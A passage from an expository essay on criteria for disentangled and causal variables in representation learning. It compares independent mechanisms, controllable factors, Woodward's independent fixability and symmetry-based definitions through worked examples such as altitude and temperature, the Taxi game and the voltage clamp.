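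The ICM principle does not clearly favour the causal variables either. The system can also be described through the noises, as two mechanisms with no arrow between them, and these are independent too. Counting the mechanisms that change between environments may not decide between the two descriptions. If someone installs heaters that add 5 °C everywhere, one mechanism changes in each description, the one for temperature in the causal description and the distribution of u₂ in the noise description.

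Suppose a thermostat holds every station at 12 °C, whatever its altitude. This removes the arrow between the causal variables, altitude and temperature. But the higher a station lies, the further 12 °C is above its predicted temperature, so u₂ now depends on altitude. Lifting a station now changes its altitude but not its temperature, so the causal variables have a selectivity score of 2, while the code with z₂ − az₁ scores 1.5 when a = 1. In this example, holding the effect at a fixed value favours the causal variables, whereas small pushes favour the noises.

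Requiring orthogonal influences can also favour the causal variables. Suppose altitude moves a dot on a display to the right and temperature moves it up. Their influences are at right angles, but those of the noises are (1, a) and (0, 1), whose dot product is a. The orthogonality condition of Simon and colleagues therefore excludes the noises here, even though an agent would find them through its pushes.

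### Effects that arrive later

The calculation also assumes that z₂ responds before the agent takes the next picture. Suppose the agent lifts a thermometer and takes the next picture before the thermometer has cooled. In this picture z₁ has risen by 1 and z₂ has not changed, so the causal variables score 2. The quantity z₂ − az₁ has changed by −a, so the code that contains it scores only 1.5 when a = 1.

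Many physical systems would behave like this if filmed with a fast enough camera. Schölkopf and colleagues describe such systems with differential equations of the form dx/dt = F(x), where x stands for all the variables. After a short time dt, the variables equal x + F(x)dt. A sudden push to one variable therefore changes how fast the others move before it noticeably changes their values. Shadows are an exception in practice, because they move too quickly.

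The delay helps the causal variables only because one-step selectivity misses the thermometer's later cooling. Thomas and colleagues use three-step policies and compare the first code with the last, so the noises have the advantage again if the cooling finishes within three steps. The variables an agent learns can therefore depend on how often it observes its environment, even when the mechanisms and available actions stay the same.

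### Which agent, and which actions?

Suppose the small square is an agent that can move only diagonally. Each move changes both its horizontal position p and its vertical position q by 1, so each coordinate has a selectivity of one half. But a move up and to the right changes p + q by 2 and leaves p − q unchanged, and a move down and to the right does the reverse. The sum and the difference therefore each have a selectivity of 1, for a total of 2, compared with a total of 1 for p and q. This agent would learn p + q and p − q, while an agent that moves along the axes in the same world would learn p and q.

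An agent with both kinds of move has no reason to prefer one code over the other, since both reach 2. Adding a single diagonal move to the four ordinary ones, as Thomas and colleagues did in one test, does not create a tie. By the coordinate-based measure, p and q still score 2, but the sum and difference reach only 1.5 because no move changes p − q alone.

Longer policies make the choice harder. An agent with only ordinary moves can step right and then up, which changes p + q and leaves p − q unchanged. An agent that can get from any state to any other can change one coordinate of almost any code and then restore the rest, as long as the resulting combination is possible. Requiring that a suitable policy exist therefore rules out very few codes. A preference for short policies would help, since changing p takes one ordinary move and changing p + q alone takes two. For the agent that moves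 diagonally, however, the same preference would favor p + q and p − q. Weinberger and colleagues describe a related assumption in causal reasoning, that an intervention on one variable does not consist of finely tuned changes to many others.

This dependence on the agent may be acceptable for planning, because a planner needs to know what its own actions change. Schölkopf and colleagues likewise say that the right level of detail for causal variables depends on the task and on which interventions are possible. The dependence is a more serious problem if the factors are meant to describe the world for everyone. Two robots with different controls could learn incompatible factors from the same room, even though both sets met the standard of selectivity.

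Some factors are beyond any agent's control. The position of the sun determines the direction of every shadow in an outdoor scene, and the mechanism that sets it has nothing to do with how people arrange the objects. The ICM principle counts the sun's position as a factor, but the control principle does not, because no policy changes it. The encoder can even increase selectivity by shrinking the sun's coordinate. If this coordinate changes by 0.1 between pictures while the agent changes a box's coordinate by 1, the box's selectivity is only 0.91.

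Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues accept this limit. Their desk lamp has a weight and a shape that the agent cannot change, and they do not try to separate these properties. They acknowledge that some tasks require uncontrollable variables, and suggest that agents with more control over their surroundings could learn more factors. One could also count changes that nobody makes on purpose. Weinberger and colleagues point out that nature often varies one thing independently of others, which makes natural experiments possible. The sun would count, because it moves the shadows without moving the objects. But the learner would have to work out when such a change occurred, since its record of actions would not show it.

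The Taxi game has a different difficulty, because the passenger moves only when riding in the taxi. Driving an empty taxi changes only the taxi's position, but driving with the passenger inside changes both positions equally, so each has a selectivity of one half. Replacing the passenger's position with its distance from the taxi reverses the problem. Driving with the passenger then changes only the taxi's position and driving empty changes both variables, so neither encoding works well in every state.

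A longer policy can move the passenger and leave the taxi where it started. The taxi picks up the passenger, drives two squares, drops the passenger off and drives back. Whether the passenger's position is separately controllable therefore depends on how long a policy may last. The ICM principle separates this factor more easily because the passenger's position has its own rule, which is to follow the taxi when the passenger is inside and otherwise stay the same.

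Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues compare the effects of single steps, so the coupling violates their assumption that each action affects one factor. They note that this may make a perfect separation score impossible in Taxi. Their method still learned variables for the passenger's position, as pictures generated from different values of these variables show.

### Independent fixability

In *Downward Causation and Levels*, the philosopher Woodward proposes independent fixability as the condition for variables to be distinct enough to be cause and effect. It must be possible to set each variable to any of its values by an intervention, while separate interventions set the others to any of theirs. This allows one factor to affect another, as long as an intervention could prevent the effect. Saying "hello" and saying "hello" loudly fail this test, because nobody can do the second without the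 first.

Altitude and temperature pass, because a thermostat can cancel the cooling effect of altitude. The taxi and passenger also pass, because a game could begin with them on any two squares.

Woodward's main example is the nerve cell. The voltage across its membrane affects how easily ions flow through channels in the membrane, and the flow of ions changes the voltage. Changing either one therefore changes the other, which would lower the selectivity of both. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley separated them with a voltage clamp, a device that holds the voltage at a chosen level regardless of the ion flow. Other interventions can alter the channels while the clamp is on, so the variables are independently fixable even though they influence each other.

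The condition resembles free combination, but it concerns the combinations that interventions could produce rather than those that occur in the data. Objects from the limited 3D printers violate free combination, but their shape and colour are still independently fixable because painting the objects could produce the missing combinations. The condition also differs from the ICM principle, because it doesn't limit how much information one mechanism contains about another. When settlers choose sites for their pleasant temperature, the ICM principle fails, but altitude and temperature are still independently fixable.

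One objection is that independent fixability often allows several sets of variables. On an unlimited plane, p + q and p − q can take any combination of values, just as p and q can. The noises for altitude and temperature can also take any combination of values. *Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) treats this as a general problem. Peter Spirtes had shown that two different sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well, which suggests that there may be no single correct set. Eberhardt extends the result to linear structural equation models.

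Woodward could reply that he offers a test for a proposed set of variables, and that more than one set may pass. The test does exclude sets in which one variable is defined by the others. For example, total cholesterol includes both low-density and high-density cholesterol, so nobody can change low-density cholesterol while holding high-density and total cholesterol fixed. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* uses total cholesterol to illustrate a related problem. An instruction to raise it is ambiguous because one could raise either kind, and the two can affect health differently.

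Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021) show in *Variable Definition and Independent Components* that badly defined variables can also mislead programs that search for causal graphs. They propose detecting such variables by breaking the data down into statistically independent components. The independent noises can therefore help to check a set of causal variables, even if the noises themselves are not the factors one wants.

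A harder objection is that Woodward's condition relies on a broad notion of possibility that, as he acknowledges, he doesn't explain. He counts a combination as possible even if the laws of cause and effect exclude it, as long as logic, definitions and certain structural facts about the system allow it. A raised toaster lever with a lowered rack is not a contradiction, so the lever and rack are two variables if only logic limits what is possible, but one variable if the bolts that join them count as part of the structure. An experiment such as the voltage clamp can show that a combination is possible, but failing to produce one doesn't show that it is impossible.

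### Factors as symmetries

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) begins with transformations of the world instead of variables. Its example is an object on a grid that can move horizontally or vertically and change its colour around a circle of hues. When the object leaves the grid at one edge, it reappears at the opposite one. These transformations form a group, which means any two can be combined and any one can be undone. The group splits into three subgroups, for horizontal movement, vertical movement and colour.

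A representation is disentangled relative to such a split if it has a separate part for each subgroup, and each subgroup changes only its own part. The code must also change in step with the world. In the linear version, which *Learning Group Structure and Disentangled Representations of Dynamical Environments* (2020) adopts, this means that

f(g·x) = ρ(g)f(x),

where g is a transformation of the observation x, f is the encoder, and ρ(g) is a matrix that applies the corresponding change to the code.

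This definition resembles separate control, but it allows a factor to have several coordinates, which is useful for describing the orientation of a solid object. Turning a book by 90 degrees around one axis and then another gives a different result from making the same turns in the opposite order. Rotations around the three axes therefore don't form separate subgroups, so orientation is a single factor. Selectivity would still push the encoder to give each coordinate of the orientation its own policy.

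The answer still depends on the choice of split. On the wrapped grid, every movement can be split into steps to the right and diagonal steps up and to the right, and the disentangled coordinates for this split are p − q and q. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that some splits would even mix position with colour, but they call such splits unnatural and suggest that agents can find the natural ones by acting. Gravity, for example, helps agents distinguish vertical from horizontal movement. But the agent that moves only diagonally shows that acting need not lead every agent to the same split.

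The example with z₁ and z₂ fits this pattern. Suppose an agent can raise or lower stations and heat or cool them by any amount. A part of the code that changes with heating but not with lifting must depend only on z₂ − az₁, so giving each action its own part of the code picks out the noises. If each lift comes with enough heating to keep the temperature steady, the same approach picks out altitude and temperature instead.

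Caselles-Dupré and colleagues argue that this definition requires interaction. They tested the definition with an agent on a small plane whose edges wrap around. A variational autoencoder first learned the agent's two coordinates, up to scale, from still images. Another network then learned from recorded moves how each action changed the autoencoder's code. Interaction was therefore needed to learn the effects of the actions but not, in this case, to find the coordinates, which the encoder's own bias may have favoured.

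They also trained a model to learn the code and the actions' effects together, with every effect linear. The code then needs four numbers instead of two, because each position must become a point on a circle. With twelve columns, a step to the right turns one of these points by 30 degrees. They fixed in advance which two numbers each action could change, so the experiment did not test whether an agent can discover the split on its own.

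Many actions do not form a group. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues give the example of eating an item, which the agent may not be able to undo. Walls cause the same problem. If a grid has a wall on its right side, a step right from either of the last two columns ends in the last column, so no single reverse step can restore both starting positions. The wrapped grid avoids this problem because it has no walls, unlike most real rooms.

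The table compares these criteria with the orthogonality condition of Simon and colleagues, which needs neither actions nor several environments.

| Principle | Claim about the world | Data needed | Variables recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent causal mechanisms | Mechanisms neither inform nor influence one another | Usually several environments or interventions | Causal variables or noises, depending on the further assumptions |
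| Independently controllable factors | Some policies change one factor and little else | Observations before and after actions | Whatever the agent can change separately, often the noises if effects are immediate |
| Independent fixability | Interventions could set the variables to any combination | Experiments, or knowledge of what is possible | None by itself, since it tests a proposed set |
| Symmetry-based disentanglement | Reversible transformations split into separate subgroups | Records of transformations and a choice of split | One part of the code for each subgroup |
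| Orthogonal influence with free combination | Factors move the observation at right angles and can take any combination of values | One unlabelled dataset | Factors up to order and separate rescaling, under further conditions |
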